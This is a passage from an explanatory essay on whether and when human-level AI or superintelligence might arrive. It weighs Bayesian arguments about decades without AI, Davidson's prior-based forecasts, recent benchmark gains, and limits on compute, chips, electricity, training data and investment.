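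The yearly chance may be unusually high now because effort is growing so fast. The same post quotes Carl Shulman's argument that computing power for AI has been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history. If nobody knows how much is needed, faster growth raises the chance of reaching the right amount in any given year. The post's author objects that this works only if *all* the necessary inputs are growing, and thinks the supply of people with deep new ideas about intelligence has grown much less. If Shulman is right, the yearly chance will fall when computing power grows more slowly. The slowdown would delay AI, and could prevent it if growth stopped short of the amount needed.

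Funding and interest can also fade. AI research has gone through two long slumps, known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI had not lived up to its promises, and Britain cut most of its support for the field. American military funding also fell in the 1970s. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, but these were expensive to maintain and hard to extend. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and a second winter followed.

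Both AI winters ended, so they only delayed progress. Suppose the yearly chance that AI arrives is 1% in normal times and zero during winters, which take up a quarter of all years. The chance that it arrives within a century falls from 63% to about 53%, but it is still certain to arrive eventually. If the active periods keep getting shorter, however, AI may never arrive. For example, if the first lasts 40 years and each later one is half as long as the one before, they add up to only 80 years, and the chance of AI ever arriving is about 55%. Two winters are too few to show such a pattern, and *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* suggests another winter is less likely because language models could already make a lot of money. Lost interest would block AI permanently only if every later generation also stayed uninterested or kept to a ban.

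A winter may also make superintelligence arrive more suddenly, with little warning, when research resumes. Gloor points out in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that software improvements matter more on more powerful hardware. If hardware kept improving while AI research stalled, the yearly chance could jump well above its old level once research recovered.

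## What a long absence of AI would show

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. Seventy years later, they still haven't succeeded. Some sceptics think this shows that something fundamental is in the way. Their argument runs:

1. If human-level AI were possible and people kept trying to build it, it would have arrived by now.
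2. People have kept trying, and it hasn't arrived.
3. So human-level AI is impossible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is doubtful, because many possible things take a long time to achieve. In his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers eventually reached, and the median time was 75 years. The list shows that 70 years of failure is ordinary for something that turns out to be possible, but it can't show that AI is possible, because it leaves out goals that nobody reached.

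A long absence of AI would make a barrier more likely, though it wouldn't prove that there is one. How much more likely depends on how soon AI should have arrived if nothing were blocking it.

### How much the absence counts

Suppose that in 1956 someone gave a probability b to a lasting barrier, and thought that AI would otherwise have a constant yearly chance h of arriving. With a barrier, AI is certain to be absent after T years. Without one, the chance that it is still absent is about e^(−hT), as in any calculation with a constant yearly chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

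P(barrier after T years without AI) = b / (b + (1 − b)e^(−hT)).

Suppose there are 1,000 worlds, 100 of which have a barrier, so b is 10%, and suppose h is 2%. After 70 years, none of the 100 blocked worlds has AI. Of the other 900, about 678 have it and 222 don't. Someone who knows only that their world has no AI could be in any of 322 worlds, and 100 of those have a barrier, so the probability of a barrier has risen from 10% to 31%.

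The table gives the result for other yearly chances, always starting from 10%.

| Yearly chance if there is no barrier | After 70 years | After 200 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 1/300 | 12% | 18% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 12% | 23% |

A long absence of AI is evidence of a barrier only to the extent that we expected AI to arrive in that time. If AI had a 2% chance of arriving each year, it had a 75% chance of arriving within 70 years, so its absence is fairly surprising. If the yearly chance was 1 in 300, the chance over 70 years was only 21%, and that long without AI should barely change our estimate of whether a barrier exists.

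The formula also leaves out the possibility that someone who expected AI quickly and didn't get it was wrong about the yearly chance of building it, rather than about whether it is possible. Suppose they start with a 10% probability that there is a barrier, 45% that the yearly chance is 2%, and 45% that it is 0.1%. After 200 years without AI, the probability of a barrier is 21%, compared with 86% if a 2% yearly chance were the only alternative. The probability that the yearly chance is 2% has fallen below 2%, and the probability that it is 0.1% has risen to 77%. A long absence is therefore strong evidence that AI is hard to build, but much weaker evidence that nobody can ever build it.

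The result also depends on when we start counting. Davidson estimates that computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable in about 2000. If nobody could have succeeded before then, only 26 of the 70 years count. At a 2% yearly chance of success, those 26 years would raise the probability of a barrier from 10% to about 16%, instead of 31%.

Someone could also count the years without AI from much earlier, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since civilization began. Davidson considers a start in 5000 BC. Technology advanced very slowly in the ancient world, so a year then should count for much less than a year now. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 is worth only about 140 to 220 modern years. Counting every year equally would make the absence of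 AI look like much stronger evidence that AI is hard to build.

### The letter in the desk

The discussion so far has assumed that the yearly chance of success stays the same however many years pass without it. In some searches, each failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, even though it also lowers the chance that the search will succeed at all.

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) illustrates this with a search for a letter. There is an 80% chance that your assistant put it in one of your desk's eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that he left it somewhere else. You open the drawers one by one, and the ones you have opened so far are empty. How likely is it that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

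Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* solves this by adding two imaginary locked drawers to stand for "somewhere else", so that the letter is equally likely to be in any of ten drawers. Once n drawers have been opened and found empty, 10 − n remain, of which 8 − n are real. The chance that the letter is in the desk is then (8 − n)/(10 − n), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − n).

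| Empty drawers so far | Chance it is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer is evidence that the letter is not in the desk, so the chance of finding it there falls. But the chance that it is in the next drawer rises, because fewer places remain where it could be.

*hope function*, a forum post about the puzzle, suggests checking for AI each year in the same way, and argues that this answers a common reason for scoffing at old forecasts. Suppose that in 1960 a forecaster gave AI a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next eight decades and a 20% chance of never arriving. By 2020, six decades had passed without AI. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster should then have lowered the chance of AI ever arriving from 80% to 50%, but raised the chance of it arriving in the 2020s from 10%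 to 25%. To an outsider, the forecaster would seem to have learned nothing from 60 years of failure and to have become more excited about the next ten.

People find this hard. Falk and colleagues asked 61 students about the desk and about a similar problem, waiting for a late-night bus that might have stopped running. Only 12 students realised that the overall chance falls while the chance for the next step rises, and nobody got a full set of numbers right. The usual mistake was to hold one of the chances fixed. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept every drawer at 10%, so they subtracted ten percentage points from the desk's chance for each empty drawer and ended up at 10% instead of 33%.

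People can ignore failures to build AI by staying 80% sure that it will arrive whatever happens, or they can give those failures too much weight by subtracting a fixed amount from their confidence for each failed decade.

The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises only if the searcher remembers which drawers are empty. Falk and colleagues also imagine an absent-minded professor who immediately forgets where she has looked and may open the same drawer again. Her search is memoryless, meaning that if the letter is in the desk, each look is as likely to find it as the one before. After seven failures, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 61%, and the chance that her next look will find it from 10% to under 8%. After 50 failures, the chance that it is in the desk is only about 0.5%.

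AI research is like the orderly search when researchers can list the possibilities and cross them off. They might be able to do this with amounts of computing power. Davidson estimates that running a program as demanding as a human brain for two weeks, long enough to find its bugs, would take about 10^21 operations. His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution performed about 10^41, which is 20 tenfold steps higher. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will arrive somewhere in that range, spread equally across the steps, and a 10% chance that it never will. Each step starts with a 4.5% chance. If AI hasn't arrived after the first ten steps, the chance that it will arrive in the rest of the range has fallen to 82%, but the chance for the next step has risen to 8.2%.

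GPT-3, the largest system when Davidson wrote, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so researchers had covered fewer than three of the 20 steps. On this view, decades of failure with much smaller computers had shown very little.

The research is more like the professor's search when groups repeat one another's failures, or when nobody knows how many possibilities there are. Looking for new algorithms seems closer to the professor's search, because there is no list of possible ideas, so ruling one out doesn't make any other much more likely to work.

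AI researchers can also try the right approach and fail to see that it works, like someone who opens the right drawer and misses the letter. Falk and colleagues mention this kind of careless search but don't work through it. If you had a 50% chance of overlooking the letter, there would still be a 67% chance that it was in the desk after you had searched all eight drawers once. In AI, researchers were already experimenting with neural networks in the 1950s, but it took decades of better hardware and more data before the networks could recognise photographs well. Anyone who had ruled them out after the early disappointments would have been wrong.

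### Laplace's rule and its flaw

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) gives a memoryless model of AI, quoted in the editor's notes to an online transcript of the chapter by Falk and colleagues. Each year, the toss of a weighted coin decides whether AI arrives, but nobody knows the weighting. If the coin came up "AI" 10% of the time, the chance of 56 years without AI would be only 0.3%. If it came up "AI" 1% or even 0.0001% of the time, 56 such years would be no surprise. Fifty-six years without AI therefore count heavily against AI being very easy, but hardly help to decide between an expected wait of 200 years and one of two million.

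Davidson develops this kind of model much further. He asks what someone isolated since 1956 should believe if they had since learned only how much effort was going into AI and that human-level AI had not arrived. His definition of human-level AI also requires the AI to do the work for no more than a human would charge.

He starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Assume that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first year every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). For AI in 2020, with 64 failed years, that was 1/66. To get the chance of another 16 failures, multiply:

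65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80.

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves only the first numerator and the last denominator. So Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is much too high. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Nobody should have been that confident in 1956, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The estimate for 2036 is too high because the rule's starting probability was too high, and 64 failures weren't enough to correct it.

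The rule also gives different answers depending on how someone divides time into attempts, even when the facts about AI stay the same. If each attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade is 83%. If each lasts a month, it is 99%.

### Where Davidson's 4% comes from

Davidson keeps the idea of an unknown but constant chance and makes four choices that Laplace's rule had fixed:

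- **The start date.** This is when failures begin to count. He mostly uses 1956.
- **The trial definition.** This is what counts as one attempt, such as a year of work.
- **The first-trial probability.** This is the chance that the very first attempt succeeds.
- **The number of virtual successes.** This controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

The term "virtual success" comes from treating the starting estimate as a summary of imaginary earlier attempts. Laplace's rule is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is equivalent to having seen one success and 299 failures, so another 64 failures don't change the estimate much. If the estimate starts at 1/100, then after 50 failures it is 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the reaction too weak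 with ten virtual successes and too strong with a tenth of one, and prefers using between 0.5 and 1.

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson admits that his evidence for it is fairly weak. He compares AI with several broader groups of events. Scientific fields have a good record of reaching their central aims, which suggests a figure between 1/3000 and 1/50. But by his count researchers were pursuing about ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expected fewer than one to succeed in every 20 years, which suggests a chance below 1/100 for each. Technologies that transform work and society have also been very rare. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

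With one virtual success, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(300 + n). By 2020, n was 64, so the chance was 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958,

which leaves a 4.2% chance of success by 2036.

If nobody had tried before 2020, the same calculation would have given a 299/315 chance of failure in the first 16 years, or a 5.1% chance of success. So 64 years of failure lowered the estimate by less than one percentage point. The estimate is low almost entirely because of the starting assumption, in 1956, that AI would be hard. Davidson concludes that people who give AI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 can't justify this by past failure alone. They need to have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, or to have some other evidence.

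### Counting effort instead of years

A year of research in 2020 involved far more people and computing power than a year in 1960. Davidson therefore also counts one attempt for each 1% increase in either all the AI research ever done or the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far.

Nobody knows even roughly how much effort AI needs, and measuring attempts by percentage growth in effort allows for that. It also means that faster growth produces more attempts each year. Davidson estimates that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which amounts to about ten attempts, compared with 4.3%, or about four attempts, for American research as a whole. Computing power was growing much faster still.

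These are his estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2036:

| One attempt is | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The estimates based on computing power depend on some speculative assumptions. Davidson had to guess how much computing power is equivalent to a given amount of research, and how much companies would spend. He assumed the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036 in his cautious scenario and $100 billion in his aggressive one.

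For his overall estimate, he gives 30% weight to each of the three definitions and 10% to human-level AI being impossible. He then reduces the weight of any version of the model that made early success likely, since no one has succeeded so far. This gives an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. More pessimistic choices, including a 20% initial weight on "impossible", give 1% and 5%. More optimistic ones give 18% and 35%.

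The weight on "impossible" is where Davidson's model meets the sceptics' argument. He works out how far 64 years of failure should raise it from a starting point of 20%, using calendar years as attempts:

| Chance of success in the first year, if AI is possible | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% |
| 1/300 | 23% |
| 1/100 | 29% |
| 1/50 | 37% |
| 1/20 | 52% |
| 1/10 | 67% |

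Davidson finds the jump to 52% or 67% implausible, and takes it as a strong reason to choose a first-year chance below 1/20. A sceptic could argue instead that if AI really had a 1/20 chance in the first year, its absence is good evidence that it is impossible. The table doesn't show which of them is right. But the sceptic needs a reason to think that AI would be that easy if it were possible, which is an odd claim for a sceptic to defend.

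Davidson calculated in advance that if human-level AI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Part of that drop reflects the further failures to build it, but much of it is because fewer years are left.

### Objections to the model

The model gives every attempt the same chance of success, even though researchers build on earlier work. Davidson discusses this objection in his reply to Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser, two academic reviewers of his report, and doubts that a more realistic assumption would change the result much. He tested models that divide AI into different numbers of independent parts, adjusting each model to give a 25% chance of success in the first century. The chance of AI by 2036 is 4.2% with one part, 5.4% with two, and 6.9% with 100. The estimates rise because adding parts makes success less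 likely in the early decades and more likely later.

That defence works only if nobody knows how many parts are left. Davidson calculates the odds when the number is known, assuming that researchers have worked on every part since 1956 and that each part follows Laplace's rule. If one part is still unsolved in 2020, the chance of finishing by 2036 is 20%. If two are unsolved it is 4%, and if three are unsolved it is 0.8%. These odds are the same whether researchers have already solved none of the other parts or 997 of them, because the model assumes that success with one part is no guide to the difficulty of the next. Davidson calls that assumption aggressive, and it is hard to believe, since most people who had seen 997 parts solved would expect the last three to be solved too.

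Reviewers also suggested other groups of events for estimating the first-trial probability. Davidson accepts that the choice is subjective and that someone could reasonably pick a number at least three times higher or lower than his. The mathematics is sound, but the report's biggest weakness is that most of its answer comes from this number, which nobody knows how to measure.

Another worry is that the method could make anything look likely, and would give even finding the philosopher's stone a decent chance. Davidson says it wouldn't, because the inputs would be different. People searched for the stone for centuries, no serious scientific field is looking for it now, and there was never much reason to think it could exist. Human-level AI has a large research field, and human brains show that general intelligence is possible. These are good reasons to treat the two differently, but they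 come from outside the model.

He also concedes that his judgements might not change much if the goal were slightly harder or easier. His 8% is for human-level AI. Superintelligence would presumably take longer, but the model can't be used to estimate how much longer.

### Evidence other than "not yet"

Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems can do. In 2021 he thought this made his model too optimistic about the next few years, since the best systems were far from human level. The same omission could make it too pessimistic once systems improve. He meant the 8% as a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence.

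A barrier below the human level should be visible in that evidence. Progress would slow down even though companies kept spending more on research and computing power. Systems built in different ways would level off below human scores on many kinds of test. If only one method stalled, that method might just be a dead end. The plateau would also have to last longer than the earlier AI winters did. If the barrier affected just one ability, such as learning unfamiliar rules, scores on tests of that ability would stay near zero while scores on other tests rose.

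Results from 2025 and 2026 don't look like this. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI system solved about 5% of them when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared that the test could no longer measure progress.

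ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best score among leading systems was 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. According to the foundation, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

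METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, more than 270 times GPT-4's figure.

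Each of these measurements has limits:

- **FrontierMath.** Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the 5% and the 97.6% come from different sets.
- **ARC-AGI-3.** Scores depend on the software around the model. On the day Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing long records of its past actions. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is human-level AI.
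- **Time horizons.** A system that succeeds half the time also fails half the time, which would be unacceptable in most jobs. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20%.

The measurements' limits mostly affect the exact numbers. Even if every recent figure were a fifth too high, time horizons would still have grown more than 200-fold. But all three measurements use tasks that a computer can present and score. Most jobs include work that is harder to test, and a barrier could still exist in that work.

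Suppose someone thought in 1956 that there was a 10% chance of a barrier below the human level, and that without one, AI had a 1/300 chance of arriving each year. After 70 years without AI, they should have raised the 10% to 12%. If gains as fast as the recent ones are five times as likely without such a barrier as with one, a ratio chosen only for illustration, those gains should then lower their estimate to about 2.7%. The few years of measured progress would change the estimate more than the 70 years without AI, because such a long wait was likely even with no barrier.

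Neither kind of evidence counts for much against a barrier *above* the human level. If AI were going to stall just beyond human ability, it would still improve in the same way until it got there, and a test on which the best systems already score nearly 100% can't show where they will stop improving.

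## Whether growth in computing, money and ideas can last

AI improved quickly in 2025 and 2026, but companies were also putting far more money and computing power into it each year, and they can't keep up those increases forever. A shortage of resources could block superintelligence even if no law of nature rules it out. If training a superintelligent system took 10^35 operations, and humanity never managed to put more than 10^32 into one system, nobody would ever build it. If humanity could reach 10^35 in three hundred years, the shortage would only delay superintelligence.

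### How growth affects the yearly chance

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train an AI system. Researchers have already tried amounts up to those used for today's largest systems, so if their methods stay the same, only larger amounts offer a new chance of success. The yearly chance of success therefore depends on how fast training compute grows, both in Shulman's argument and in Davidson's estimates based on computing power.

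Suppose that each doubling of training compute has a 3% chance of producing human-level AI. If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 times, and the yearly chance is 1 − 0.97^2.3, or about 6.8%. If it grows only 1.4-fold a year, it doubles about once every two years, and the yearly chance is about 1.5%. The 3% is invented, so only the comparison between the two growth rates matters.

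| Yearly growth in training compute | Doublings a year | Yearly chance of AI | Years until the total chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.3 | 6.8% | 10 |
| 2.5× | 1.3 | 3.9% | 17 |
| 1.56× | 0.64 | 1.9% | 35 |
| 1.4× | 0.49 | 1.5% | 47 |
| none | 0 | 0% | never |

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year for five years and by a factor of 1.4 a year after that. AI has a 30% chance of arriving in the first five years. If it doesn't, it has only a 7% chance of arriving in the next five, and the total chance doesn't reach 50% until about year 28. If growth stops completely after the first five years, the total chance stays at 30% forever, so computing power can become a lasting barrier if it stops growing too soon, even if it never shrinks.

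The illustration leaves out better algorithms, which could make an amount of computing power that failed in the past sufficient.

### AI by about 2030, or probably much later

Some forecasters think AGI has a good chance of arriving by about 2030, but that the wait could be much longer if it doesn't. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, argues that companies can't keep increasing computing power and research staff at current rates much beyond 2030. It concludes that if AI that can contribute to AI research doesn't arrive before 2028–2032, the chance of it arriving each year will fall substantially.

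Assuming no major pause, 80,000 Hours gives very rough odds of 40% for AI with transformative effects in the next few years, 30% for a somewhat later arrival before 2036, and 30% for everything else, including decades in which AI improves but the world stays fairly normal. These figures can easily move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day". The 30% for a somewhat later arrival reflects an expectation that a slowdown would be gradual, so companies that had nearly succeeded by 2029 could still finish a few years later.

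*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year, partly because companies were spending more and partly because each dollar bought more computing power. Once spending levels off, growth would slow to about 1.4-fold a year, all of it from better value for money. The post projects a 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028, but without rising budgets, the next increase of that size would take until about 2050.

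One commenter on the post expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year instead, which would cut those 22 years to about 17. Another thought that if growth in computing power slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress wouldn't obviously slow until 2031 or 2032, because researchers take time to make full use of the computers they already have.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects an earlier slowdown. In *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026), he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". One reason is that companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting answers right, as quickly as they had been. It used to take up a tiny part of training compute, so companies could increase it much faster than the total. Ord thought they could raise it about tenfold before it matched the rest of training, and perhaps tenfold again after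 that. By October 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, it already accounted for most training compute, so it can now grow only about as fast as the total.

Ord also thinks test scores make progress look broader than it is, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers. He acknowledges that someone may find a new way to use extra computing power, as has happened before.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving a system's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. This means error is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing power. A million-fold increase takes under nine years if computing power grows fivefold a year, but 41 years if it grows 1.4-fold a year. This is a strong reason to expect slower progress once budgets stop rising, though the error would keep falling as long as computing power kept growing.

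### Chips and electric power

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether limits on power, chip manufacturing, data or communication speed between chips would stop training compute from growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by then, an increase similar to the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It found that power would run short first, followed by chips. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still found that growth in computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy could feasibly continue to 2030. It named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

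The supply of chips has kept growing fast since then, but more slowly than in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record for the largest single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months. Individual companies can outpace the total supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so their combined share can double only about twice before it reaches 100%.

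The supply of AI chips has had a similar one-off boost. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the world's leading AI chips, and until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips now take up around half of that capacity. Once that share doubles, the supply of AI chips could grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories.

Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Even with ASML working at full capacity, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). That growth rate lowers the yearly chance in the illustration above from 6.8% to 1.9%.

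More money could ease the shortage. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that TSMC spent $150 billion on factories and equipment over five years, and that the chip designer Nvidia's 2025 earnings could cover the last three years of that spending. If AI earned trillions of dollars, its developers could pay for far more factories. The factories would still take years to build, and a war over Taiwan could destroy many existing ones. But people could rebuild them elsewhere, so even a war would probably only cause a delay.

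Electricity supply is also slow to expand. 80,000 Hours calculates that if AI chips keep selling at the current rate, they will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028. Selling ten times as many would raise that to at least 40%, which would require a huge number of new power stations. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times the usual price for it. Epoch AI estimates that AI uses roughly equal amounts of power for training, experiments and answering users, and companies can spread the work of answering users over many sites.

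Another tenfold increase after that would take about four times the current US electricity supply, unless chips became more efficient or companies built elsewhere. Limits on power therefore rule out many more decades of fivefold growth. They would stop progress permanently only if people could neither generate more electricity nor get more computing from each unit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* predicts that improvements in software, chip technology and chip production will all level off eventually, possibly well before they reach physical limits.

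### Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks hardware is already near its limit. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that people who write about superintelligence treat computing as an abstract process and forget that it takes place in physical machines. A chip has to move data from memory to the circuits that do the calculations, and this gets much harder as the distance grows. Smaller transistors make calculation more efficient but help much less with moving data. Memory takes up almost all the area of a modern chip. Engineers could easily add more circuits for calculation, but the memory couldn't supply them with data fast enough.

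Dettmers says that GPUs, the chips that train most AI systems, stopped becoming better value for money around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and calculations with shorter, less precise numbers. Those numbers have shrunk from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, and he thinks going further would bring only trade-offs. Engineers might run out of better ways to connect chips in 2026 or 2027.

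He then argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. For years, better GPUs supplied much of that growth, so AI could improve steadily at a roughly constant cost. Without better GPUs, costs have to rise exponentially, and in December 2025 he said scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He expects a superintelligent system to face the same diminishing returns, so it couldn't improve itself very far.

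Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads a team at the computing company Together AI, replied that same month with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's summary in *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that developers waste most of their existing computing power. Chips in leading training runs often perform only about 20% of the calculations they could, and chips in systems answering users often perform less than 10%. Better software and chips designed to work together could recover some of this unused capacity. Fu adds that the AI systems of late 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so they didn't show what the newest chips could do.

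Dettmers and Fu debated their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). They agree that chips deliver far less than their advertised speed. Dettmers blames the time spent moving data, which he thinks engineers can't reduce much further, while Fu thinks better engineering can recover a lot of the lost performance.

Evidence from 2026 favours Fu in the short run. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that training with 4-bit numbers is 1.9 times as fast as with 8-bit numbers, though NVIDIA sells the chips.

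But Fu's argument doesn't remove the limit either. Raising use from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computing power by five, the equivalent of one year's growth at fivefold a year. With NVIDIA's 1.9-fold gain, the total is 9.5-fold, or about seven years of growth at 1.4-fold a year. A gain of that size could matter a lot if human-level AI is close, but very little if human-level AI needs a million times more computing power.

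Dettmers's list of one-off improvements is also weaker evidence than it looks. A comment on *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that much of the long-run improvement in chips probably came from one-off factors. If so, running out of the known ones doesn't show that engineers won't find others.

His title also claims more than his argument supports. If steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, then slower growth in resources would slow progress but not stop it. And he thinks AGI should include physical work such as folding laundry, so his claim that it will never happen is partly about robots rather than superintelligence.

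In a forum comment posted as tim_dettmers, he gave another reason for pessimism. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and he thinks no conventional computer will ever fit so much computing into so little space and power. He may be right, but a computer doesn't have to be that efficient, since a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

### Training data

Language models learn from text, and the supply of human writing grows slowly. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model trained in 2028 or 2029 on a $140 billion computer might need 1,400 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That figure assumes a common design that uses only a small part of the network for each token, which saves computing power but needs more text. Two models released in early 2025 were trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Developers can reuse text about five times with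 little loss, and they still get some benefit from reusing it up to 15 times. Fifteen passes through 40 trillion tokens would provide 600 trillion, less than half of the estimated need.

Developers can also create new data by having a model attempt, say, 100,000 mathematics problems, keeping the correct solutions, and training the next model on them. 80,000 Hours thinks this largely solves the data shortage, since a computer can check the answers. *Slowdown After 2028* expressed more doubt that such training would create new abilities, because it might only bring out those the model already had. It cited tests in which the original model, given enough attempts at each problem, solved more problems than the version with extra training.

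Results since then make a low ceiling less likely, at least in mathematics. In August 2025, 80,000 Hours forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had mastered the test by September 2026. Companies also changed other things about their systems during that period, so better training may not explain all of the gain. Progress could be much slower in business strategy and other work without clear right answers, because such work gives AI a weaker signal to learn from.

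A shortage of text is a good reason to expect slower progress from training on ever more text, but not to expect AI to stop improving for good. Children learn language from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, so learning from much less text is possible. Nobody knows how long it will take to make machines learn as efficiently.

### Money

*Slowdown After 2028* estimated the cost of one of the largest 2026 training systems, a site in Abilene, Texas, at $22–28 billion. At the rate costs were rising, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post described the 2028 figure as barely plausible and the 2030 figure as probably out of reach unless AI had become much more capable by then.

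Spending has risen quickly since. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reported that the four companies planned to spend 77% more on buildings and equipment in 2026 than in 2025. The $725 billion is almost the price of the imagined 2030 system, though it covers everything the four companies build in a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

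Companies can keep this up if AI earns enough to pay for it. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading AI companies' revenue exceeds $100 billion a year and was growing 5.5-fold a year in 2026. At that rate, it would reach $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of the world's economic output, in about two and a half years. Revenue couldn't keep growing fivefold a year for long after that, because it would soon exceed the output of the whole economy.

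Revenue might also stop growing much earlier. 80,000 Hours describes a future in which AI masters every task with a checkable answer but stays poor at long, messy ones. Once AI companies had automated the checkable tasks, they would have little more to sell. Free models would catch up with the best commercial ones, profits would shrink, and investors would stop paying for larger systems.

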